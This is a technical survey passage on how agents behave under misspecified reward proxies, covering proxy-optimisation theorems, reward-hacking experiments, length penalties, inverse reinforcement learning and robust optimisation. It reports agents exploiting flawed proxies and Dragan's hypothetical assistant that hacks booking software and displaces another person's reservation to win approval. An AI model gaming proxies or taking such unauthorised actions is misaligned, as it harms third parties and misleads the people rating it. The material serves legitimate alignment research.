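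This isn't necessarily a disaster, because the minimum may be tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 units each of diversity and well-being, that no attribute can fall below zero, and that the proxy counts only revenue and engagement. True utility starts at 16. As the agent shifts resources toward revenue and engagement, true utility rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5, and anyone who stopped there would have judged the proxy a success. True utility then falls to about 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach zero, while the proxy rises throughout, from 2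 to 14.1.

The loss can be far greater if an omitted attribute can fall a long way. Take two attributes, $x$ and $y$, both starting at zero, with $x+y\le 0$ and

$$U=-e^{-x}-e^{-y}$$

so that further gains in either attribute are worth less and less, while further losses hurt more and more. The proxy rewards only $x$. Moving 0.1 units from $y$ to $x$ lowers true utility from −2 to −2.01, which nobody would notice. Moving 5 units lowers it to −148, and moving 10 units to about −22,000.

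The main theorem identifies when this must happen. Suppose that, for every utility level $u$, the set of feasible states with utility at least $u$ is compact, which here means that it does not stretch to infinity in any direction. Then optimising any incomplete proxy eventually drives true utility to $u$ or lower, provided that some omitted attribute has a low enough minimum. Since $u$ can be any number, the eventual loss has no limit. Conversely, if the set is not compact for some $u$, the guarantee fails for some proxy.

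Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition that is easier to check. They define the sensitivity of an attribute as the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it,

$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}$$

Three conditions are together sufficient: each attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute grows and eventually approaches zero; utility and resource use are both sums of separate terms for each attribute; and every attribute always uses resources at or above some minimum rate. The example with $x$ and $y$ meets all three. It would fail the first if utility were $2x+y$. Each unit moved from $y$ to $x$ would then raise true utility by 1, however many the agent had already moved, and the omission would do no harm.

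Diminishing returns therefore reduce the loss when the objective gives a cost a slightly wrong weight, as they did for the factory. If the objective omits the cost, however, they ensure that the agent eventually gives up something valuable for something nearly worthless.

The theorem is a limited guide to practice because it describes what happens if optimisation continues indefinitely, without showing how soon utility starts to fall, and it requires an omitted attribute that the agent can push very low. When *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) was reviewed for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, one reviewer summarised the result roughly as showing that an optimal agent does arbitrarily badly if some part of the space is arbitrarily bad. The meta-review reported doubts about whether the results apply to current real-world systems. Those doubts seem fair for an agent with limited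 time and few resources to shift, but they have less force for a system that runs for years and is steadily improved.

Incomplete proxies can also be safe over short distances. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider an agent that never wastes resources, meaning that it reduces an omitted attribute only when this helps the proxy. They prove that if the proxy contains the attributes with the highest sensitivity at the starting point, any improvement in the proxy close to that point also improves true utility. The designer would then have to update the proxy before the agent moved too far. Without the assumption about waste, even a brief run is not guaranteed to help, since the agent might destroy much of something valuable for a tiny gain on the proxy. The strategy with the best worst case is then to switch the agent off immediately.

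### What happens when agents train on flawed proxies

In 2022, Pan and colleagues ran one of the first systematic tests of these ideas. They built nine misspecified proxies across four simulated tasks: traffic control, the response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and an Atari game in which a plane flies over a river. They trained agents on the proxies, usually varying the size of the neural network by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and measured the true reward the agents earned.

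Five of the nine proxies caused misalignment, meaning the true reward fell as the agents became more capable. In four of those five, the fall was sharp and came with a visible change in behaviour. In the on-ramp task, small networks learned to merge by slowing the other cars slightly, and larger ones learned to stop. When the COVID-19 proxy ignored political costs, the larger network imposed restrictions much earlier. This kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, but it meant strict rules when the public could see few signs of infection.

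Four of the proxies gave an existing cost the wrong weight, and these are the closest to a small cost error:

| Task | Cost with too low a weight | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration | No |
| Traffic | Lane changes | Yes, sharply |
| COVID-19 | Harm to health | No |
| Atari | Jerky movement | No |

A separate experiment by Pan and colleagues qualifies the Atari result. They kept the proxy that underweighted jerky movement but varied the length of training. At first the true reward rose along with the proxy, but with more training the true reward fell while the proxy kept rising. So whether the wrong weight did harm depended on how capability was measured, and a designer who stopped training early would have missed the harm.

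Other increases in capability had similar effects. Finer control over acceleration in the traffic task left the proxy reward roughly constant but lowered the true reward. Wider COVID-19 testing, which gave the agent better information, tended to lower the true reward slightly.

The proxy and the true reward can be highly correlated across runs even when the policy is bad, so checking their correlation may not catch these failures. Pan and colleagues measured it over 30 runs of each policy, once early in training and once when the proxy reward was highest. The correlation was lower at the later point but usually still strongly positive, even where the true reward had dropped. The exception was the on-ramp task in which the proxy used speed instead of commuting time, where the correlation was negative.

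They also tried to detect bad policies by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted one. They scored each detector by how often it rated a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The best score was 88.9 per cent, but every detector scored below 60 per cent on at least one task.

The researchers designed the errors, so five failures out of nine can't be used to estimate how often real proxies fail. Some of their proxies also worked better than one might expect. In the Atari game, the true reward was the score, which the player normally earns by destroying enemies, but one proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks shot less, but they survived so much longer that they scored more points by passing checkpoints.

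Laidlaw and colleagues measured how much harm optimizing a bad proxy can do compared with leaving a reasonable policy unchanged. They used the traffic, COVID-19 and insulin simulations, a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes, and a language model. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs; higher is better.

| Task | Reference policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
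|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| COVID-19 | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | – |

In every task, training on the proxy alone produced a policy worse than the starting policy. The traffic penalty grew 25-fold and the insulin penalty eightfold. The last column shows that the tasks left plenty of room for improvement, so the agents were able to learn but learned the wrong thing. For the language model, a large reward model stood in for the true reward and a smaller one was the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train on the large model because they found that enough optimisation could exploit it too.

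Several of these proxies came from Pan and colleagues' list of failures, so they were not a random sample either. But all of them correlated with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour, so each would have passed a sensible check. A suitable penalty for departing from the reference policy prevented nearly all the damage.

The insulin task also shows that the choice of true reward depends heavily on whose costs count. Laidlaw and colleagues took the patient's health as the true reward, with a proxy that gave priority to saving money on insulin. Pan and colleagues instead used medical risk as the proxy and the total expense for a patient who could not easily afford treatment as the true reward. Their larger networks lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. At the prices they assumed, $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, avoiding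 one visit would pay for about 4,200 extra units, but the larger networks' treatment still cost more overall.

### Changing one cost at a time

More recent experiments vary one cost and keep everything else fixed. Many of them concern the length of a language model's reasoning. Long reasoning is expensive, so developers add a small penalty for each token (word fragment) the model writes.

*PACE* (2026) derives a limit on how high that charge can be. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns nothing, and each token deducts $\alpha$ points. Reasoning is worthwhile only if the total is positive, so $\alpha$ must be below $1/L^*$, where $L^*$ is the number of tokens in the shortest correct solution. At a charge of 0.0005, solving a problem that needs 500 tokens still earns 0.75 points. Solving one that needs 10,000 would score −4, so the best policy is to give up immediately.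 If hard problems are rare in the test set, giving up on them will barely lower the average score. But a charge low enough for the hardest problems does little to shorten solutions to the easy ones.

Experiments fit this picture fairly well. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that a penalty on the whole response cut response length by over 56 per cent on average but reduced accuracy by 3.9 per cent on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. A fixed penalty on each reasoning step severely hurt performance on harder competition problems. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) found that accuracy collapses when an excessive penalty makes answers shorter than the model needs.

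In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested much smaller weights. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with a reward for correct answers and a bonus for short ones, then added a length term for wrong answers and varied only its weight. With a weight of 0.01, a thirtieth of the weight on the bonus, the model was using about half as many tokens as the original by step 400, and its accuracy on MATH-500 had fallen only from 88.8 to 87.8 per cent. By step 800, accuracy had fallen to 65.4 per cent.

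Such a small weight could matter because of the training algorithm, GRPO. For each question, GRPO generates a group of answers, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group with both right and wrong answers, a length weight of 0.01 hardly counts next to correctness. If every answer is wrong, the rewards differ only because of length, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight. In a group of two wrong answers of different lengths, the adjusted rewards are +1 and −1 whether the weight is 0.01 or 10. A cost that is negligible on average can therefore become the entire training signal on questions the model cannot yet answer.

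The evidence for this explanation is mixed. All three non-zero weights that Lee and colleagues tested led to collapse, but so did one of the two runs with a weight of zero, and the largest weight took longest to fail. Their claim that the adjusted rewards can grow without limit as the answers become similar in length cannot be right, because in a group of 16 no answer can be more than about 3.9 standard deviations from the average. Their reward formula also penalises short wrong answers more than long ones, while their analysis assumes the reverse. The runs did collapse, and the weight does cancel mathematically, but a handful of runs on a single small model cannot establish that the cancelling caused the collapses.

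Errors in the assumed costs of tool use appear less harmful, as long as the objective doesn't leave a cost out entirely. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) varied a penalty on tool calls and found that a moderate one improved performance, a very large one reduced accuracy, and a broad range in between worked about equally well. It probably helps that the penalty has less effect while the model is still inaccurate. The result was much worse in *ParaVT* (2026), which trained models to use tools on video. Without a penalty for skipping tools, the average number of tool calls fell from 2.5 to zero by the seventh training step.

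Robots trained with an energy penalty mostly show gradual trade-offs. *Learning Energy-Efficient Air--Ground Actuation for Hybrid Robots on Stair-Like Terrain* (2026) describes five versions of a step-climbing robot, trained from the same starting point with energy weights of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. As the weight rose, the energy used to climb one step fell steadily from 740 to 505 joules. Reliability dropped early, then held steady until the weight became large. The comparison includes only runs that climbed the same number of steps, because a robot that climbs less would otherwise look efficient. *LoComposition* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a four-legged robot. Higher energy weights made it more efficient but less able to cross difficult ground, and it learned to walk at every weight tested.

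The difference between robots and reasoning models probably comes from how a small cut in effort affects performance. A robot that uses slightly less energy climbs slightly less reliably, but a model that stops just short of the solution gets the answer wrong, and it would save more tokens by not trying at all.

### When errors do no harm

The bound $\rho\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$ covers every policy that training might produce, including many that it never will. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, ask where training actually goes. They study policy gradient methods, the usual way to train language models by reinforcement learning, which adjust the model in small steps that raise its expected reward. In the simplest version of their analysis, the model has a score for each possible output $y$, a higher score makes the output more probable, and training changes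 the score at the rate

$$\pi(y)\left(r(y)-\bar r\right)$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the current probability of the output, $r(y)$ is its proxy reward, and $\bar r$ is the average proxy reward of the model's outputs.

An error on an output that the model hardly ever produces has little effect, because $\pi(y)$ is tiny. An error also tends to be harmless if the output's proxy reward is below the model's initial average, unless the output is in fact the best one. Training makes such an output less likely anyway, so it matters little whether the proxy rates it as bad or terrible.

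Some errors even speed up training. Suppose the best output earns 1, a mediocre one earns 0.8 and all others earn −1, and the model is initially much more likely to produce the mediocre output than the best one. With accurate rewards, training first concentrates nearly all the probability on the mediocre output. The average reward is then close to 0.8, the best output is very rare, and progress almost stops. If the proxy reward wrongly gives the mediocre output −1, training moves straight to the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start.

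By the same reasoning, scoring a bad but common output moderately too high can delay learning, even if the proxy still scores another output higher.

The theory covers only a single prompt, a simple type of model and exact gradients. The result about mediocre outputs also assumes that raising one output's score does not directly change another's. If the best and mediocre outputs are similar, learning one may help the model learn the other.

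The guarantee for rare outputs also weakens very quickly as training continues. To ensure that errors on a set of outputs change the final probabilities by no more than $\epsilon$, their total initial probability must be at most

$$\frac{2\,\epsilon}{D\,e^{10B^2T}}$$

where $D$ is the largest of the errors, $B$ the size of the largest feature vector, which is how the model represents an output, and $T$ the training time. With $D=B=1$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the limit is about one in a million at $T=1$ and about one in 24 billion at $T=2$. An error on one output in 10,000 would be far outside it.

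The traffic agents also show that a behaviour's rarity under the reference policy does not always prevent training from reaching it. Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp, but the agents learned to, probably because waiting a little longer before merging slightly raises the average speed. An agent could therefore learn to stop through a series of small changes, each of which increased its reward. A theory that models only one prompt and one output does not include this gradual path.

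Shang and colleagues tested the idea on real language models by asking for answers that met two constraints, where a constraint might be starting with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint met, and the other gave a full point only for meeting both. When one constraint was much easier to meet at the start of training, models trained with the half-point reward sometimes learned to meet only that one, while models trained with the all-or-nothing reward learned to meet both. When the model was about equally likely to meet either constraint at the start, both rewards tended to work. There were exceptions, including some where the half-point reward succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

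They also used the theory to improve the standard test of a reward model, which counts how often it ranks a better answer above a worse one. Their version doesn't count a mistake if all the worse answers still score below the language model's average, since such mistakes should be harmless. They trained four language models with 13 reward models and compared the test scores with the improvement in a stand-in for the true reward. The new test usually predicted the improvement better than the old one, but the correlation never reached 0.4, and in some settings it was negative.

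## When costs are inferred from human behaviour

People find it hard to put numbers on their preferences, so designers often estimate costs from what people do. The standard method is inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward function that would explain a person's behaviour, rather than for a good policy given a reward function. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is its largest published application. Using 110 million trips from Google Maps, researchers estimated how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

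A designer who only wanted to reproduce those trips could copy them directly. An inferred reward function can also guide an agent in situations the data don't cover, but then it matters whether the function reflects what people want.

### From behaviour to costs

Inverse reinforcement learning needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how people's preferences lead to their actions. The simplest model is that people always take the best action. Suppose the courier can choose only between route A (4 hours and 6 units of wear) and route C (10 hours and no wear), and takes A every day. Under this model, one unit of wear must be worth less than an hour, so $w$ is below 1. The courier's choices don't narrow $w$ any further, because every value below 1 explains them equally well.

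A more common model is Boltzmann rationality, in which people choose better actions more often but not always:

$$\Pr(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the long-run value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and behaving optimally afterwards. The inverse temperature $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the better action. A closely related model assumes that people maximise their reward plus a bonus for randomness, as in entropy regularisation.

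Noise in the courier's choices makes them more informative. Route A is better than C by $6-6w$ hours, so the log odds of choosing A are $\beta(6-6w)$. If the courier takes A on 73 per cent of days, the log odds are about 1, and with $\beta=1$ the designer infers that $w$ is about 0.83. Developers commonly use the same formula, with two answers in place of two routes, to train reward models on people's preferences.

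### Measuring the effect of a wrong behavioural model

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, ask how wrong a behavioural model can be before the inferred rewards become unreliable. Let $f$ be the assumed model and $g$ the true one, each turning a reward function into a policy. A person with the true reward function $R^*$ follows the policy $g(R^*)$. With unlimited data, the algorithm returns some reward function $R_h$ that explains this policy under the assumed model, so $f(R_h)=g(R^*)$.

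The assumed model is $\epsilon$-robust to this misspecification if every such $R_h$ is within a distance $\epsilon$ of $R^*$, whatever $R^*$ is. The definition also requires that the error stay within $\epsilon$ when the assumed model is correct, and that the assumed model can explain any policy the true model produces.

The distance can't simply compare rewards number by number. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 changes the numbers enormously but no decisions, while reversing the sign of some very small rewards hardly changes the numbers but reverses every preference. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already proved that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when a combination of three changes turns one into the other:

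- multiplying all rewards by the same positive number
- moving reward between earlier and later steps so that the discounted effects cancel, known as potential shaping
- moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average

The distance ignores all three changes. For each reward function, Skalse and Abate take the smallest version that the second and third changes can produce and scale it to length 1. The distance is half the length of the line between the two results, which equals $\sin(\theta/2)$ if the angle between them is $\theta$. It is 0 when the rankings are the same, 1 when they are opposite, and about 0.71 when the two results are at right angles. A small distance guarantees that optimising one reward function causes little regret under the other, relative to the gap between the best and worst policies.

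By this measure, a wrong $\beta$ is harmless as long as the algorithm can rescale every reward. If the assumed $\beta$ is half the true one, the inferred rewards are twice as large as they should be, which changes no decisions. In the courier example, however, the designer has fixed the cost of an hour at 1, so the whole error goes into $w$. If the true $\beta$ were 2, the same behaviour would mean that $w$ was 0.92.

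Errors in the discount factor or the transition probabilities are much more serious. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the usual behavioural models is $\epsilon$-robust for any $\epsilon$ below 0.5, however small the error. The result for the discount factor requires only that actions affect what happens next.

### How a slightly wrong discount factor reverses a preference

A version of their three-state example shows why. A person can go straight to a destination and earn nothing, or take a two-step detour. The table gives two possible reward functions.

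| | First step of detour | Second step | Value of detour at $\gamma=0.90$ | Value of detour at $\gamma=0.91$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward 2 | 181 | −200 | 1 | −1 |

Reward 2 is like a loan of 181 points that the person repays with 200 points one step later. Someone with a discount factor of 0.90 values the detour at 1 point under either reward function and takes it equally often, so observing their choices cannot show which reward function they have. An algorithm that assumes a discount factor of 0.91 will infer that the detour is worth 1 point at that discount factor. This is correct for Reward 1, but under Reward 2 the detour is worth −1 point. Because the person has only this one decision to make, the inferred ranking is exactly backwards under Reward 2, and the distance is 1.

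The threshold is 0.5 because, if two true reward functions lead to the same behaviour but are a distance of 1 apart, any answer must be at least 0.5 from one of them.

Using the person's own discount factor for the final agent does not solve the problem. The algorithm might infer that the detour costs 181 points and then earns 200. The detour is then worth 1 point at the algorithm's assumed discount factor of 0.91, which fits the person's behaviour, but −1 point at the person's own factor of 0.90, which does not.

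The smaller the error in the discount factor, the larger the rewards must be to cause a reversal. If the algorithm assumed 0.901 instead of 0.91, the loan would have to be 1,801 points with a repayment of 2,000. The theorem covers arbitrarily small errors because it doesn't limit the size of the cancelling rewards.

Wrong transition probabilities cause a similar problem. Suppose a person walks on a slippery floor, where a step to the right is equally likely to go straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down. One reward function gives 1 point for each of these moves. Another deducts 1 point for going straight right and gives 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1 point, so the person is equally keen to step right under either. An algorithm that assumes a dry floor will infer that going straight right is good, even if the person has the second reward function and loses a point for that move.

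Skalse and Abate also prove that no continuous behavioural model can guarantee a distance below 1 when the observed policy is slightly wrong. With $\beta=1$, someone who prefers one of two actions by 0.01 points chooses it 50.25 per cent of the time, and someone with the opposite preference chooses it 49.75 per cent of the time. A measurement error of half a percentage point could reverse the inferred preference. The reversal would do little harm, because the person would lose only 0.01 points each time. It counts as the largest possible error only because the distance ignores scale.

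### When the error stays bounded

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, though they too begin with a catastrophic case. They measure the error in the behavioural model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model predicts the person's action probabilities exactly and large when the person often takes actions to which the model assigns very low probability. They measure the error in the inferred reward by the squared distance between the true and inferred values of the reward function's parameters $\theta$.

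In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, preferring low numbers when $\theta$ is near 0 and high numbers when it is near 1. The true $\theta$ is near 0, but the person is also attracted to a narrow band next to 1, which makes numbers there a billion times as likely as otherwise. If the algorithm sees the person pick 1, it infers that $\theta$ is near 1, which is almost as wrong as possible. Yet the behavioural model is nearly perfect, with a divergence of only about 0.01 if the band covers a trillionth of the range.

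Hong and colleagues prove that, when actions are continuous, for any set of observations there can be an assumed model arbitrarily close to the person's true behaviour in every state that still gives a squared error in the inferred costs of more than half its maximum. This can happen even when each observed action is the single one the person was most likely to take.

The construction depends on placing the person's quirks exactly where the data fall. The "most likely" action may also be very rare, because the probability is spread over a continuous range. In the example, the person picks a number from the band about once in 1,700 tries, so ten observations would almost never all fall within the band.

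The error is bounded if the behavioural model is strongly log-concave. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downwards at a rate of at least $c$ everywhere. If $D$ is the average divergence over the states the person visits, under the true parameters $\theta^*$, then the inferred parameters $\tilde\theta$ satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\le\frac{2}{c}\,D$$

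The published proof drops a term that could be negative, but with unlimited data a shorter argument gives the same bound. Let $L(\theta)$ be the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to the person's actions. The algorithm chooses $\tilde\theta$ to minimise $L$, so the curvature ensures that $L(\theta^*)$ exceeds $L(\tilde\theta)$ by at least $\frac{c}{2}\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2$. $L(\theta^*)$ equals the entropy of the person's behaviour plus $D$, and no model can bring $L$ below that entropy, so the difference is at most $D$.

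Log-concavity is plausible when raising a reward makes some actions steadily more attractive and others steadily less so. Hong and colleagues give an exception, a small grid in which moving up is best when a reward is low or high but not when it is in between.

They also derive a bound on $D$ for a person whose discount factor differs from the assumed one. The bound shrinks in proportion to the difference but can be very loose. With four actions and rewards of at most 1 point, it is about 9 for discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, and 400 for 0.98 and 0.99.

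Such a bound is compatible with Skalse and Abate's finding that no error in the discount factor is safe, because Hong and colleagues assume that only one set of parameters best fits the person's behaviour. The loan example violates this assumption, since Rewards 1 and 2 fit equally well. Skalse and Abate object that the assumption fails in most real problems.

### Experiments with biased people

Hong and colleagues tested their conclusion in grid worlds where the agent could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 point or risk a longer route past lava to a goal worth 3. The algorithm had to infer the value of the goal from simulated people who underestimated the risk of slipping or cared too little about the future. In a spacecraft-landing game, it had to infer where the landing pad was from simulated pilots who misjudged the engine's power or were still learning. The error in the inferred reward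 grew with the divergence, but less than proportionally, and a small divergence never produced a large error.

The researchers then recorded ten people playing the game. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate them. As they gradually shifted the algorithm's behavioural model from near-optimal play towards this policy, the inferred location became more accurate.

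These results are encouraging but narrow. In every experiment the algorithm inferred a single number within a fixed range, so it could not infer large rewards that cancel out. With one unknown cost, the error shrinks as the assumed discount factor approaches the true one. For example, if a van driver with a discount factor of 0.98 is indifferent between an hour of servicing now and a breakdown 50 steps later, the breakdown must cost about 2.7 hours. A designer who assumes 0.99 will infer 1.7 hours, which is 40 per cent too low, while one who assumes 0.981 will be only 5 per cent too low.

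*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines which restrictions on rewards have this effect. Restricting only the true reward function or only the algorithm's answers changes little, but restricting both can help. If rewards depend only on the state and the action, not on where the action leads, the slippery-floor example cannot arise. If only one transition earns a reward, the loan example cannot arise either. However, the designer has to be sure that the true reward function obeys the restriction.

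Observing people in more than one situation also helps. If the person in the loan example could stop after the first step, under Reward 2 they would take the 181 points and leave. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a guarantee for people who are slightly mistaken about their objective. If one reward function close to the true one explains their behaviour in every environment considered, the inferred reward works about as well in new environments as the people do, apart from the usual estimation error. Someone who looks only a few steps ahead may not meet this condition.

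Ordinary human biases can also be too large for results about small errors to apply. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) reports that wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself did. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because a better one is too far away to notice. An algorithm that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the nearby reward is almost as good as the distant one.

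Inferred costs can be wrong because the data are incomplete, even when the person is behaving sensibly. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that medical records may omit things that a doctor could see. Good decisions then look like mistakes, and the inferred rewards can be misleading. Their method finds the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the decisions look optimal.

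People who rate an AI system's work may also lack information. In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) imagined a user who asks for a table at a full restaurant. The system hacks the booking software and replaces somebody else's reservation. The user sees only the confirmation and gives a thumbs-up. More ratings from equally uninformed users would strengthen the wrong conclusion. Dragan recommends that systems stay uncertain about the reward function, which helps when the data don't settle a question, such as whether a lot of persuasion is as welcome as a little. But staying uncertain does not correct systematically biased feedback, which can lead a system to rule out the true costs.

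## Optimising for the worst plausible costs

A designer who cannot settle on one cost model can keep several and look for a policy that does acceptably under all of them. The uncertainty set $\mathcal R$ contains every cost model that the designer considers plausible. Worst-case optimisation scores each policy by its return under whichever of these models is least favourable to it, then picks the policy with the highest score:

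$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{r\in\mathcal R}\ U_r(\pi)$$

Suppose the courier knows only that a unit of wear is worth $w$ hours, where $w$ is between 0.8 and 1.2. Raising $w$ never lowers a route's total cost, so the worst case for every route is $w=1.2$. The total cost is then 11.2 hours for route A, 10.7 for B and 10 for C, so the courier takes C.

In this example, worst-case optimisation means planning for the top of the range, so the policy can still jump from A to C as the top passes 1. The method does more than plan for a single cost model when no one model is the worst for every policy.

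### A finite list of cost models

Suppose the courier's firm is unsure about both wages and repair prices, and has two price lists. On the first, an hour costs 1 point and a unit of wear 1.2 points. On the second, an hour costs 1.2 points and a unit of wear 0.8.

| Policy | Cost on list 1 | Cost on list 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 11.20 | 9.60 | 11.20 |
| Always B | 10.70 | 10.92 | 10.92 |
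| Always C | 10.00 | 12.00 | 12.00 |
| A with probability 5/9, otherwise C | 10.67 | 10.67 | 10.67 |

A courier who must take the same route every day should take B, although B is not the best route on either list. Mixing A and C is better still. Taking A more often raises the average cost on list 1 and lowers it on list 2, and the two averages are equal when the courier takes A five times in nine. This mix guarantees only the average cost, since a single trip along C still costs 12 points if list 2 is correct.

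With one cost model, some corner of the polytope of occupancy measures is always best. With several, the worst-case return is the minimum of one linear function per model. Its highest point can lie between corners, so the best policy may have to randomise.

Finding that point is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves efficiently. Let $\mathcal D$ be the polytope of occupancy measures and $r_1,\dots,r_K$ the cost models. The unknowns are the occupancy measure $d$ and a number $t$:

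$$\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad & t\\
\text{subject to}\quad & t\le \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,r_i(s,a)\quad\text{for } i=1,\dots,K\\
& d\in\mathcal D
\end{aligned}$$

The constraints keep $t$ at or below the return under every cost model, so the largest feasible $t$ is the best worst-case return. Dividing the solution's $d(s,a)$ by the total time spent in state $s$ gives the policy's probability of taking action $a$ there.

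McMahan, Gordon and Blum presented an early version of this program in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (2003). Their robot had to cross a room to one of three goals while staying out of view of a hidden sensor. An opponent could put the sensor in any of four places, facing any of eight directions, which gave 32 cost models. The best plan was to choose randomly among several paths.

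They also found a way to use ordinary planning software, which handles only one cost model at a time. Their algorithm keeps a short list of policies and finds the mixture of cost models that is worst for that list. It then plans for this mixture as if it were the true cost model, adds the resulting policy to the list, and repeats until planning produces no new policy. On their path-planning problems, this was at least ten times as fast as solving the linear program directly.

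### When the order of max and min does not matter

The courier chooses a policy without knowing which price list is correct. If the courier could see the list first, the best route would cost 10 points under list 1 and 9.6 under list 2. The worst case would then be 10 points instead of 10.67, so the worst-case cost can depend on whether the courier chooses before or after seeing the list.

The difference disappears if the uncertainty set also includes every weighted average of the two lists. Adding these averages does not change the worst case of any fixed policy, because the policy's return is linear in the costs, so it is lowest on one of the original lists. But it does worsen the worst case for a courier who chooses a route after seeing the costs. In an average with two thirds of the weight on list 1, an hour and a unit of wear each cost about 1.07 points. Routes A and C then both cost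 10.67 points and B costs 10.77, so even a courier who knows these costs cannot get below 10.67.

Grand-Clément proves that the order of the maximum and minimum never matters when the uncertainty set is convex (it contains all weighted averages of its members) and compact (it is bounded and includes its boundary). The return is linear in the costs and in the occupancy measure, and the occupancy measures also form a convex and compact set, so the maximum and minimum can be swapped by a standard minimax theorem.

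A worst-case policy is therefore also a best policy for one particular cost model, the least favourable average. But McMahan and colleagues warn that finding this average and planning for it can fail. At the courier's least favourable prices, always taking A is as good as the mixture, yet it can cost 11.2 points. Because the two policies tie at those prices, the courier needs the original linear program to work out how to divide the trips.

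### Sets with too many corners to list

Designers often describe an uncertainty set by limits instead of listing its members. If each of 100 rewards lies in its own interval, the set has $2^{100}$ corners, or about $10^{30}$, but 200 inequalities describe it completely. With duality, designers can work directly with the inequalities.

Write the limits as $Gr\ge h$, with one row for each inequality. Multiply each inequality by a non-negative number $y_j$ and add them all up. If the multipliers satisfy $G^{\top}y=d$, the left-hand side of the sum is the return of the policy with occupancy measure $d$. So for every cost model in the set,

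$$\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\,r(s,a)\ \ge\ h^{\top}y$$

Any such $y$ therefore proves that the return cannot fall below $h^{\top}y$. The duality theorem of linear programming adds that, if the set is bounded and not empty, the best proof of this kind gives exactly the worst-case return. The designer can then search for the policy and its proof together:

$$\max_{d\in\mathcal D,\;y\ge 0}\ h^{\top}y\quad\text{subject to}\quad G^{\top}y=d$$

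This is again a linear program, with only one extra variable for each inequality. For many sets with curved boundaries, a similar step produces a convex program, which is usually also tractable.

### Memory and the starting state

Remembering past states and actions doesn't help the agent. Grand-Clément shows that a policy that uses only the current state can achieve any occupancy measure that a policy with memory can, and the return depends only on the occupancy measure.

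Adding averages of cost models to the uncertainty set is harmless only if the agent cannot learn its costs as it goes. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One always earns 1 point and the other nothing, but the agent does not know which is which. If it never sees its rewards, it can do no better than choosing at random, which guarantees half a point per step, or a total discounted return of 5 at $\gamma=0.9$. If it sees its rewards, it knows which action is better after the first step, and its return rises to 9.5. But if the uncertainty set also includes averages of the two possible cost models, both actions may earn half a point. The agent then has nothing to learn, and the guarantee falls back to 5.

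The best worst-case policy may also depend on where the agent starts. With a known cost model, there is always a policy that is best from every starting state. Grand-Clément gives an example where this fails. In a simplified version, the agent acts once, and $t$ is an unknown number between 0 and 1. In state 1 the agent earns $1-t$ whatever it does. In state 2 it can play safe and earn 0, or gamble and earn $2t-1$.

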